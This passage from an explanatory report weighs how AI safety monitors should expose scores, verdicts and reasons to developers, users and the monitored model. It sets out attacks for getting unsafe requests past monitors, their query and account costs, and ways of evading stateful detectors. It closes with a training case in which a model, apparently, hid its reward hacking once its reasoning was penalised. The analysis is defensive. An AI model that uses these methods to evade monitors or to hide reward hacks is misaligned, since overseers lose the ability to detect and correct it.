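| Gradient Confusion Defense | 31% | Not reported | 0.58 |

The new defense gave the most protection here, but it also changed the probabilities most. On a two-label monitor, a total change of 0.58 would move the score by 0.29, enough to turn 0.9 into 0.61. The new defense also did worse than AAA-sine on a different type of classifier, where the Square Attack succeeded on 34 per cent of ImageNet images against the new defense and 27 per cent against AAA-sine.

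Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to get around defenses. One averages repeated answers to beat random defenses, and the other switches direction when it gets stuck, to beat AAA. The better of the two succeeded on 30 per cent of images against the new defense, 36 per cent against Random Logit Scaling and 41 per cent against AAA-sine. Neither did as well against the new defense as the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 34 per cent of images in the main results, so they probably didn't exploit its weaknesses. An attack designed specifically for the new defense might do much better, as happened with AAA-sine.

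All of these experiments used image classifiers with 10 or 1,000 classes, and the Gradient Confusion Defense may depend on having that many. It works by choosing which classes' probabilities to raise or lower. With two labels, raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, and the paper's formula always gives the same direction. The only choice left would be how far to push the score towards 0 or 1. A provider would need to test the defense on its own monitor before assuming that any protection carries over.

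### Can a misleading score be calibrated?

Chen and colleagues report that AAA-linear misled attackers while reducing calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent, which seems to give honest readers a better score. However, AAA-linear includes temperature scaling and the undefended classifier it was compared with did not, so temperature scaling alone might have reduced the error just as much.

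Achieving both goals would also be harder for a monitor with only two labels. The attacks in these tests follow the gap between the two most likely classes, while calibration error depends on the probability of the most likely class. With ten classes, a defense can distort the gap and then adjust the other eight classes to bring the top probability closer to its correct value. With two labels, the gap determines the top probability, so a defense that distorts the gap also distorts that probability.

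Expected calibration error can miss the distortion. Suppose a monitor accurately scores 1,000 messages at 0.22 and another 1,000 at 0.28, so 220 of the first group and 280 of the second are unsafe. The operator then swaps the two scores. If both scores fall in the same bin, the bin's average score is 0.25 and 25 per cent of its messages are unsafe, so the measured error is zero. Yet only 22 per cent of the messages reported as 0.28 are unsafe, and a review team that starts with the highest scores will read the safer group first.

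An operator could truthfully say that such a score is accurate to within 0.06. But the reader would learn only that the score lies between 0.22 and 0.28, and a band labeled "about 25 per cent" would give the same information without reversing the order. Reversing scores over intervals wide enough to trap an attacker produces much larger errors. In the table of edits, the monitor returned 0.003 for an input that narrowly passed at 0.426.

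A provider that sells a deliberately altered score as calibrated therefore misinforms its customers about individual cases, even if the average error is small. Telling customers about the alteration would be fairer, but an attacker with a developer account would learn about it too, and the tests on AAA show how much protection that knowledge can remove.

### The objection that this only hides a weakness

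Critics argue that hiding or altering scores is a form of *gradient masking*, which means making a model's gradient hard to find without correcting the mistakes an attacker could use it to find. An unsafe request that passed the monitor before will still pass, and an attacker may find it by searching in another way. Fu and colleagues note that researchers soon broke many earlier defenses that relied on obscured gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own defense doesn't make a classifier more robust in the worst case and doesn't stop transfer attacks or decision-based attacks.

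The published success rates don't reflect this limitation because they count only attackers who keep using the scores. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, Random Logit Scaling held the Square Attack's success rate to between 49 and 60 per cent. In Mahmood and Rathbun's survey, RayS, an attack that uses only labels, fooled the same type of classifier on almost every image under the same limit on pixel changes. Random Logit Scaling leaves labels unchanged, so an attacker would do better to ignore the scores.

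The main reply is that slowing an attack is useful even if it eventually works. When Dashtbani and colleagues' attack switched direction to beat AAA-sine, its successful searches took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Part of that increase probably comes from harder images that the original attack never solved, but the longer searches give an operator more chances to notice the attack. As with hiding the score completely, the benefit depends on the operator limiting or watching queries.

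Security guidance mostly takes this view. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from a software security nonprofit, recommends a control called "Obscure confidence", which means giving users the least detail they need for their task by rounding the confidence value, replacing it with a coarse range or removing it. The operator should check that the system is still accurate enough for its purpose. Similarly, HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has a requirement to reduce the precision of AI outputs, for example by omitting or rounding confidence values. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that attackers may find unneeded class scores in logs or service responses.

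OWASP makes an exception for systems whose users need the confidence value, such as medical decision support. Even then, it recommends giving as little detail as possible, for example by rounding the value or adding noise. A developer has a good case for the exception if it uses a monitor's score to decide which reports of self-harm a counselor should read first. But the counselor needs the reports in an accurate order, so a few more bands would be better than noise.

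OWASP also notes that attackers can estimate the hidden confidence by making small changes to an input and seeing whether the output changes, and that some membership inference attacks need only labels. It says the control can resemble gradient masking, "a fragile defense if used alone", and that operators should test how much it reduces risk instead of assuming it works.

Such a test should include a label-only attack. Suppose testers need 100 queries to succeed with the full score, 120 with four bands and 600 with only verdicts. The bands then provide almost none of the added protection that verdicts do, and the operator should release them only if they improve developers' decisions enough to justify the loss. If the attack takes 500 queries with the bands, they provide most of that protection. When the defense adds noise or alters scores, the testers should know exactly how it works, because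 an attacker may eventually work it out.

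## Limiting queries and detecting probing

The protection an operator gets from hiding or blurring a score depends on how many queries an attacker can afford. Attackers usually fail with only a handful of queries and usually succeed with thousands, whether or not the score is hidden or blurred. The choice of output matters mainly for attackers whose budgets fall in between, so an operator needs to estimate what each query costs an attacker.

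### The price of a flagged query

Most research on attacks counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for security systems, because a *flagged query*, one that the monitor judges unsafe, can get the sender's account suspended. They propose a different measure:

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

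Q_total is the number of queries, c_0 is the base cost of each query, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the penalty for each flagged query. The penalty depends only on the monitor's verdict, so it applies to a harmless picture that the monitor wrongly flags but not to a disguised unsafe one that passes.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many flagged queries existing decision-based attacks make against the image classifier ResNet-50. They treated a query as flagged, and therefore penalized, if the classifier gave the image its original label. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed size of change. Some attacks limit the overall change to the image, and others limit the change to any one pixel.

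| Attack | Limit | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| Sign-OPT | Overall | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | Overall | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| OPT | Overall | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| HopSkipJump | Per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Per pixel | 328 | 244 | 74% |

In every attack, at least half of the queries were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several of the attacks to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, this took only two to three times as many unflagged queries. The redesigned attacks that limit the overall change to the input needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which is worthwhile only if an attacker would accept about a thousand ordinary queries to avoid one flagged query.

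That ratio may be realistic on social networks. Meta blocks an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from rules like these that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. They also tested the original and redesigned versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version took 311, 79 of them flagged. If an attacker had to abandon each account after seven flags, they would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one.

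The redesigned attacks give almost no weight to unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents a framework that adapts an attack to any ratio between the weights of flagged and unflagged queries. The framework helped only a little when a flagged query counted two or five times as much as an unflagged one. At ratios of 100 and 1,000, it produced changes to the image that were often about 40 per cent smaller for the same weighted total of queries. An operator should therefore assume that attackers will adapt to whatever penalty it sets for flagged queries.

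### An operator's estimate

Suppose an operator closes an account after ten flags, and an attacker can replace it for $5. HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would require 96 accounts, costing $480. At the earlier price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, all 1,752 queries would cost only about $4 in fees.

The table shows how the cost changes with the number of flags allowed and the price of an account.

| Flags before closure | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
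|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | $240 | $2,400 |
| 10 | 96 | $480 | $4,800 |
| 3 | 318 | $1,590 | $15,900 |
| 1 | 953 | $4,765 | $47,650 |

The attacker's cost depends as much on the choice of attack as on the penalty. Under the per-pixel limit, if each account costs $5 and is allowed ten flags, the accounts would cost $895 for HopSkipJump, $125 for RayS and $55 for the redesigned RayS, which needs 103 flagged queries. An operator that tested only HopSkipJump would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 16.

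Query fees can still stop an attack that avoids flags by sending huge numbers of ordinary queries. The redesigned OPT attack makes only 686 flagged queries, which cost the attacker $345 in accounts, but it also makes about 1.7 million unflagged queries, which would cost about $4,000. It would become cheaper than HopSkipJump only if each account cost about $150.

The only comparable figures for text come from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. It reports that an automated attack got past monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI that revealed only whether they had blocked an input. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's monitor, and 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's, but the companies had exempted the test accounts from bans. If even 1 per cent of the 660,000 queries were flagged, a limit of ten flags per account would add 660 accounts,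 or $3,300 at $5 each.

A strict limit also closes honest customers' accounts. At a threshold of 0.2, the shop's monitor wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of harmless messages, so a customer who sends 500 would collect about 11 flags. The operator could instead close accounts based on the share of their messages that are flagged, which is 50 per cent or more in the attacks. However, an attacker with 953 flags could lower that share to 10 per cent by adding about 7,800 harmless queries, for less than $20 in fees.

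Another option is to keep blocking at 0.2 but count only flags with scores above 0.5, which would give the same customer about one false flag every 1,000 messages. This works less well against decision-based attacks, which send many queries close to the threshold, because many of their flagged queries would score only slightly above 0.2 and wouldn't count. A compromise is to give low-scoring flags less weight and let them expire. Salmani and colleagues leave to future work penalties based on the classifier's confidence, so an operator that uses them will have to run its own tests.

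### Learning from queries that pass

Scores can help an attacker avoid flags as well as make fewer queries. In the earlier example with ten possible edits, the attacker with only verdicts who tested edits near the threshold needed 16 queries, eight of which were flagged.

Suppose an attacker who sees scores has a milder version of the input that passes with a score of 0.27, and the edits have the same effect on it as on the original. The weakest edit lowers the score to 0.23 and the strongest to 0.05. The attacker uses ten queries to rank all the edits, then applies the best two to the original and submits it as the eleventh query. This edited version passes. None of the 11 queries is flagged, so a limit on flagged queries would never affect this attacker.

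Existing score-based attacks don't exploit this advantage. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, they typically start from the original unsafe input and send only flagged queries. Even so, they may need fewer accounts than attacks without scores. The score-based Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison. If nearly all were flagged, it would use up about eight accounts, or $40, compared with $125 for RayS. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. An attack designed to learn from passing scores could cost much less, unless the operator puts every passing score in a single band.

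### Rate limits

A limit on the number of queries per minute or per day slows an attacker down even if the monitor flags nothing. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which would take about a week at one query a minute. This gives the operator time to notice, but some attacks need far fewer queries. At the same rate, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would take 29 hours and RayS's 328 would take five and a half.

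An attacker can also use several accounts at once. With 50 accounts, OWASP's week becomes three hours and 20 minutes. OWASP therefore recommends a limit for each user, an overall limit across all users, and checks such as identity verification that make new accounts harder to create. It also advises logging every breach of a limit so staff can investigate.

A daily limit can force an attacker to use more accounts, even for queries that aren't flagged. In an example from Salmani and colleagues, the social network X allows each account 2,400 posts a day and suspends it after about ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would need ten accounts because of the flags, but about 400 to send all the unflagged queries in one day. An attacker who spread them over 30 days would need only 14.

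Rate limits suit consumer accounts better than developer accounts. A person rarely sends a chatbot one message a minute all day, but a shop's assistant may handle thousands of customers an hour through a single account. If the shop labeled each customer's messages, the monitor's operator could limit each customer separately. This would help against a customer who probes the shop's assistant, but an attacker with a developer account could invent as many customers as needed. OWASP makes exceptions for systems such as emergency dispatch, where a delay could be dangerous.

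### Detecting related queries

An attacker searching for an input that passes the monitor usually sends many versions of the same query. An operator can look for this pattern even if no single query is suspicious.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed comparing each image with the others from the same account and closing the account if too many were similar. It measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker would lose. Someone trying to work out what the detector considered similar could make about 68 queries from each account before it was closed, and would learn only about 5.6 bits of information from them. The defense is good only if accounts are expensive to replace.

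*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares images from all users to catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. It stores a short fingerprint of each image and rejects any new image whose fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and reduced their success rate to zero, even when the attacker continued after detection. Against the 2019 method, 78 to 100 per cent of such persistent attacks succeeded.

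Later attacks overturned these results. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can use rejections to learn how a detector measures similarity, then adapt their queries to avoid detection. The adapted attacks raised the success rate against four detectors, including Blacklight, from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on several datasets. More recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected none of their new attack's runs, although it detected 95 to 100 per cent of the runs of competing attacks.

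Honest users also send similar images. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) names false alarms as one of the two main weaknesses of comparing individual queries. The other is that attackers can easily adapt to the comparison.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to separate attacks from harmless queries. The detector first groups similar images, then tests whether the scores within a group depend on earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each answer tends to push the score steadily in one direction, while the scores of harmless images should show no such trend. The operator can run this test without revealing the scores.

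Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones on each of two image datasets. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on the larger images.

| Sequences (100 of each) | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, retuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
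| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

In a harder test, with attack queries hidden among thousands of harmless images, the new detector's false positive rate on the larger images was 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for Blacklight at its default settings. The new detector needed up to 45 queries on average to detect an attack, so a very efficient attack might finish before being detected.

It is less clear how well the new detector would resist an attacker who knows about it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attacks of Feng and colleagues never succeeded against its first stage within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight on only 35 to 55 per cent of the larger images and none of the smaller ones, whereas Feng and colleagues reported almost 100 per cent. Lee and colleagues may therefore have tested a weaker version of the attacks. They also didn't test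 an attack designed to hide the trend in the scores.

There is less evidence for text, where similarity between queries is harder to interpret. A developer may attach the same long instructions to every customer's message, so most of its honest queries look nearly identical. Attackers can also reword a request completely. OWASP suggests watching for a series of small changes with rising confidence, which resembles Lee and colleagues' test. It also suggests watching for inputs that cover the whole range of possibilities, which may mean someone is copying the model.

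Adding up scores over a conversation can fail badly. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that does this on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended with the model giving a harmful answer. The monitor missed nearly nine in ten of those and flagged more than one in seven of the harmless conversations. This method relies on each turn of an attack looking somewhat harmful, but in role-play attacks each message can be polite and harmless. The better results from Brown and colleagues, described earlier, came from systems in which a language model read the suspicious messages together before deciding.

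### Researchers who look like attackers

Safety researchers and security testers also send many versions of requests that the monitor should block. Under the ten-flag limit, a researcher whose test needed HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would lose 96 accounts, just as an attacker would. The attacker plans for losing accounts, but the researcher may be using a university or company account that is hard to replace.

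In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that it is unclear whether legal protections for security researchers apply. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, most of which require a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a method that had obtained instructions for a chemical weapon from another company's model, and received only an automated reply. Penalizing probing could make this worse, because researchers who expect to lose their accounts have less reason to look for weaknesses or report them.

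Some professionals trigger flags in their ordinary work. Security staff, for example, do penetration testing, which means attacking their own organisation's systems with permission. Anthropic intends its Fable 5 monitors to block this work until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. It also set a wider safety margin for this model than for earlier ones, so the monitors block more harmless requests. A security team could therefore collect many flags without trying to get past the monitor.

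Closing accounts automatically is especially risky because attackers are rare. Lee and colleagues' detector flagged none of the 300 harmless sequences in each dataset, but its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. If an operator had 100,000 accounts, 50 of them run by attackers, a detector that caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 1,050 alerts, of which fewer than one in 20 would be correct. The operator should use such alerts to slow an account down or send it to a reviewer, and close it only after further evidence. It can also register researchers in advance and exempt them from closure while keeping their logs, as the companies did for AISI's test accounts.

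### Testing with a fixed budget

An operator can measure all of this together by giving testers the same budget an attacker might have. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's systems by the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because testers had put more effort into some systems than others. They counted queries only from testers who had more than 5 per cent of their requests refused by the monitor. The rate adjusts for effort but counts flagged and unflagged queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest measuring how many flagged queries an attack needs before it works.

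A useful test limits both queries and flags. Suppose testers try to get 50 unsafe requests past a monitor, using up to 2,000 queries per request. They then repeat the test with new requests of similar difficulty and stop after 100 flags, which represents ten accounts or $50. The results below are invented.

| What testers see | Requests that pass, no limit on flags | Requests that pass, at most 100 flags |
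|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 44 | 33 |
| Four bands | 43 | 31 |
| Verdict only | 40 | 12 |

Without a limit on flags, hiding the score stops only four more requests than releasing exact scores does. With the limit, hiding the score stops 21 more, while reporting it in four bands stops only two more. An operator that had tested only without the limit might have wrongly concluded that releasing the score was almost harmless.

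Testers should use the most efficient attacks they know of, including inputs prepared on an open monitor, which raise no flags until someone sends them to the operator's monitor. The operator should count each request that runs out of budget as a failed attack, because an average over successful attacks alone covers only the easier requests. It should also apply the same limits to a month of ordinary traffic. If those limits would close 300 of 10,000 honest accounts, the operator needs to loosen them and repeat the test, because hiding the score may then provide less protection.

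## Giving different readers different answers

An operator can give different readers different outputs. For example, a review team can use the exact score to sort its queue, while the person who sent the message sees only a verdict. The table shows one such arrangement.

| Reader | What they receive | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's routing, review and account systems | The exact score | Ranking cases, deferring them and adding them up |
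| Developers whose identity the operator has checked | Bands or scores for their own product's traffic | Setting thresholds that suit the product |
| The person whose message the monitor judged | A verdict with a category, a delayed response, or no notice | Fixing an honest mistake or contesting a wrong decision |
| The monitored model | Nothing by default | |

Payment companies and bot-detection services already separate their readers in this way.

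### What merchants see and cardholders don't

Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, merchants see a risk level for each payment and, on some plans, a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above counts as elevated risk and 75 or above as high risk, and Stripe blocks high-risk payments. Merchants can also look up why a payment got its score, send elevated-risk payments to reviewers, and put trusted customers on an allow list.

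Cardholders learn much less. Stripe tells merchants to present suspected fraud as a generic decline, which looks the same as a decline for an unknown reason. The same applies to lost cards, stolen cards and cards on the merchant's own block list. But when a card has expired or the security code is wrong, the merchant can tell the customer what to correct. A thief testing stolen card details could use those messages too, so Stripe accepts giving criminals some help where honest customers gain a lot.

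The generic decline makes it harder for honest customers to find out why their payment failed. Stripe suggests that they contact the bank that issued the card, but a payment that Stripe blocks as high risk never reaches the card network. The bank may therefore have no record of it, and only the merchant can see what happened.

Stripe's merchants have a strong claim to the score because they are responsible for the payments they accept. Similarly, Stripe's *Account fraud prevention* describes scores for online marketplaces and other platforms, which can lose money when a seller commits fraud or becomes insolvent. These scores correspond to probabilities, so a score of 90 or higher means the platform has more than a 90 per cent chance of losing money.

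An AI developer's incentive to prevent harm depends on the type of harm. The homework helper's developer will lose customers if children see insults, so it has good reason to choose its own threshold for insults. If someone uses the helper to get weapon instructions, most of the harm falls on other people. A provider could therefore release scores for insults but only verdicts for weapons.

Even merchants don't get the true score for every payment. Stripe changes the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure its models and collect data for new ones. It probably does this because it can't learn whether a payment was fraudulent if it blocks it, so it has to let some risky payments through. An operator that did the same with a safety monitor would have to exclude categories where wrongly letting one case through could be disastrous.

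### Bot scores that stay on the server

Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* describes a service that scores website visitors from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). The visitor's browser receives a token and passes it to the site's server, which sends it to Google to get the score. Google advises sites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking traffic, for example by sending risky comments to moderators or limiting friend requests.

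Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* says that a site needs a billing account to receive all 11 levels of the score. Google may require this for commercial reasons, but a billing account also makes a customer easier to identify.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a similar system. Its *bot score* runs from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Site owners can use the score in their own rules, and those on paid plans can see traffic sorted into named groups, such as "likely human", which covers scores from 30 to 99.

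These services show that companies can give different readers different answers at scale and still sell a useful product. None of this documentation compares attackers who see the score with attackers who don't, so we can't tell from it how many attacks this approach prevents.

### When a customer is the attacker

A bot's owner can set up a website, add reCAPTCHA to it, and send the bot there to see how it scores. Google warns that scores depend on a site's traffic and may differ on a test site, so this is an imperfect substitute for attacking the real site. A safety monitor that gives the same text the same score in every account lacks this protection, so anyone with a developer account can use it to prepare requests for another developer's product.

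OWASP recommends identity checks and giving each role only the access it needs. It also advises operators to consider how likely an attacker is to be an authorised user already, or to have taken over an authorised user's account. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each developer. The chance that an attacker controls at least one account is then about 2 per cent with 20 developers and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Identity checks can therefore protect a score that only a few partners see, but a provider that lets thousands of developers sign up should assume that attackers can read it.

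The provider could let each developer register a threshold and return only verdicts based on it. The homework helper and the crime fiction site would then get different decisions without seeing a score. However, a developer who can change the threshold freely can work out the score. They can find it to within 0.01 in seven queries by sending the same message each time and adjusting the threshold to halve the possible range. Limiting developers to one change a day would stretch this to a week for a single message, and honest developers would seldom notice the limit.

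Another option is to return verdicts immediately and scores the next day. Developers could still use the scores to choose thresholds and keep running totals for their customers. The delay would slow an attack in which each query depends on the previous score. At one score a day, the Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 would take more than ten weeks.

But a delay does little against queries that an attacker can plan in advance. In the example with ten possible edits, the attacker could test all ten on the first day and combine the best two on the second. Someone copying the monitor could send thousands of queries at once and wait for the scores.

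### When a customer passes the score on

An honest developer can also leak the score by accident. Cloudflare's *Add a request header with the current bot score* gives an example rule that attaches the score to a visitor's request on its way to the site's server. Another Cloudflare example attaches the score to the response, which goes back to the visitor. A site owner who used the second rule by mistake would show every bot its own score, much as Proofpoint's customers returned spam scores to senders.

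Developers can check for leaked scores by sending a flagged message as an ordinary customer would and searching the full response, including headers and error messages. They should also check what their support staff and outside contractors can export. The provider can slightly change the last digits of each developer's scores to trace a leaked score to its source. Rounding would remove this mark, so it is more useful for tracing accidental leaks than deliberate ones.

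### What the system's behaviour gives away

A user who never sees a score may still infer something about it from the product's behaviour. The most obvious sign is a delay. Suppose responses take an average of 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and a second check adds 0.6 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, a request that gets the second check will take longer than one that doesn't about 80 per cent of the time. An attacker who sends each of two requests ten times and compares the averages will identify the slower one more than 99 per cent of the time.

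The delay shows the attacker that the score was in the review range, even if the request eventually passed. This gives the attacker a second boundary to probe, often without triggering a flag.

An operator can test for this leak by trying to guess from response times alone which requests had a second check. If the guesses are no better than chance, the timing is safe. Otherwise, the operator can run the check while the main model is writing its answer, which hides the delay as long as the check finishes first. The operator can also hold every response for the same minimum time, though this makes all users wait. Sending a random sample of low-scoring requests to the second check makes a delay less informative and helps the operator find unsafe requests that the first monitor missed.

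A human review may take hours, and the operator can't hide that delay. The operator can still show the same message for every case under review and avoid making higher-scoring cases wait a noticeably different time.

Where a response stops can reveal even more than a delay. Anthropic's example of a refusal partway through a response includes the text written up to that point. If a monitor stops a 400-word answer at word 150, the reader learns that the earlier text passed and roughly which words pushed the answer over the threshold. With 400 possible stopping points, the location could carry up to 8.6 bits of information, compared with 6.7 for a score with two decimal places. A developer can remove the partial answer before the user sees it. To hide the stopping point from developers as well, a provider would have to check each paragraph before sending any of it, which would make the response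 appear more slowly.

Switching to another model usually reveals only the monitor's verdict, and only if the user notices a change in speed, style or quality. An operator can measure how noticeable the switch is by asking testers to guess which answers came from the substitute. If they usually guess correctly, hiding the switch does little to stop attackers. Announcing it would reveal no more than a refusal does.

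Graded warnings reveal which band a score falls in. If a service responds to a score of 0.6 with "please be careful" and to 0.9 with "this is a serious violation", a user can see which edits move a message from one warning to the other. The operator can avoid this by basing the wording on the number of flags on the account instead of the latest score.

Some actions work even if they reveal the score. Google suggests asking for a second form of identification when someone with a low score logs in. A criminal with a stolen password learns that the login looked suspicious, but still can't get in without a code from the owner's phone.

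### What the person judged is entitled to know

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum for what hosting services, which store content that users provide, must tell those users. If a service removes or demotes a post, suspends payments for it, or closes an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons.

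The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the user broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest the decision, but it doesn't have to include a score. Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest online platforms also have at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the responses.

A platform covered by Article 17 therefore can't normally hide a user's post without notifying the user. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, whose senders could use the platform's reasons to improve their next batch.

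It is less clear how far Article 17 applies to AI chatbots. Closing an account or removing a shared image fits its wording much better than refusing a single prompt, since a refused prompt may not count as stored content. But the reasons for the rule apply to chatbots too. A biologist whose account is closed by mistake may lose months of work and needs to know what to contest.

Appeals also help the operator find mistakes, but the operator can't tell from them how common mistakes are. At a threshold of 0.2, the shop's monitor flags 220 harmless messages and 180 unsafe ones. If 30 per cent of the people who sent harmless messages appeal, but only 5 per cent of the others do, the reviewers will receive 75 appeals, 66 of them about harmless messages. Harmless messages would then make up 88 per cent of the appeals but only 55 per cent of the flagged messages.

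The reviewer handling an appeal should read the message and the policy before seeing the monitor's score. A reviewer who knows the message scored 0.97 may look for reasons to agree with the score.

### Giving a reason without a score

A score by itself is a poor explanation. If the biologist learns that a request scored 0.63, they still don't know which policy it broke or what to change. In US lending, Regulation B requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give specific reasons, and saying that their credit score was too low isn't enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles many rejected applicants to see the score.

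Detailed reasons are safer to give in lending, however, because a borrower can't change their finances and reapply as quickly or as often as someone probing a monitor can reword a message and resubmit it.

A specific reason can help an attacker more than a score. Suppose each of the ten possible edits removes one suspicious phrase, and each refusal includes the phrase that raised the score most. The attacker makes the 2.0 edit to remove the phrase shown in the first refusal, then the 1.8 edit to remove the one shown in the second. The third query passes. The same search took 11 queries with exact scores and about 15 with only verdicts.

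Giving a broad category as the reason for a refusal avoids most of this problem. One of Anthropic's refusals, for example, includes the category "cyber" and an explanation that the request could enable cyber harm. Every flagged edit of the same request would probably get the same answer, so the explanation wouldn't help an attacker choose among them. A security engineer could still learn from it which policy to read and what to dispute.

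An operator can give this kind of reason automatically and leave more specific ones to a person handling an appeal. Attackers can appeal too, but they would have to wait for each answer. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to warn people who often make plainly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a time. To find out whether its reasons are too specific, an operator can repeat its tests with a fixed budget and count how many more requests pass when testers see the reasons.

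### When the law requires silence

Explaining is sometimes illegal. A US bank that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious-activity report with the government, and it can't tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has done so. In the UK, tipping off a customer about such a report can be a crime. These rules are meant to stop suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence before investigators can act.

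A bank's actions can also reveal its suspicions. Suddenly closing an account may warn its owner, so US law enforcement agencies sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open.

These rules don't give companies a general right to keep customers uninformed. The US ban covers the report and any information that would reveal it, but not every fact about the underlying transactions. The Digital Services Act requires a service to give reasons when it restricts a user, but not when it only suspects one. A platform could therefore tell a user why it removed a post without mentioning that it had also contacted the police.

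The comparison supports silence about an investigation, but not about every flag. An AI company that has referred an account to the police may have good reason not to tell the user, but that reason doesn't apply to a biologist whose ordinary request scored slightly too high. If a company chooses silence when the law doesn't require it, it could have a second employee approve the decision and set a date for telling the user, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

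### The monitored model as a reader

A model in training can learn from a monitor's output more thoroughly than any human attacker, because the training process may adjust it after thousands of judged answers. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses AI agents that earn a reward for completing a task and receive a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. In a simple version, let R_v be the reward for completing the task by breaking a rule, R_h the reward for following the rule, P the penalty, and d the chance of detection. Breaking the rule pays when:

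d × P < R_v − R_h

If breaking the rule earns a reward of 10, following it earns 4, and the penalty for being caught is 20, breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the chance of detection is below 30 per cent. Training with this penalty can make the model follow the rule or make its violations harder to detect. Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

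A score makes evasion easier to learn. A penalty proportional to the score gives the model the same guidance that an attacker gets from a score-based search. If the penalty depends only on the verdict, the model can't learn to evade the monitor until some unsafe answers pass. Some probably will over thousands of attempts, so returning only verdicts slows this learning but doesn't prevent it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar effect in a training run where Google unintentionally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Open discussion of reward hacks, measured by how often the model used hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

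According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it had improved a great deal. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

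This run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a similar run, Google hid the model's reasoning from the process that applied the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. The experiment penalized the model's reasoning and didn't use a separate safety monitor's score, so it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to evade such a monitor.

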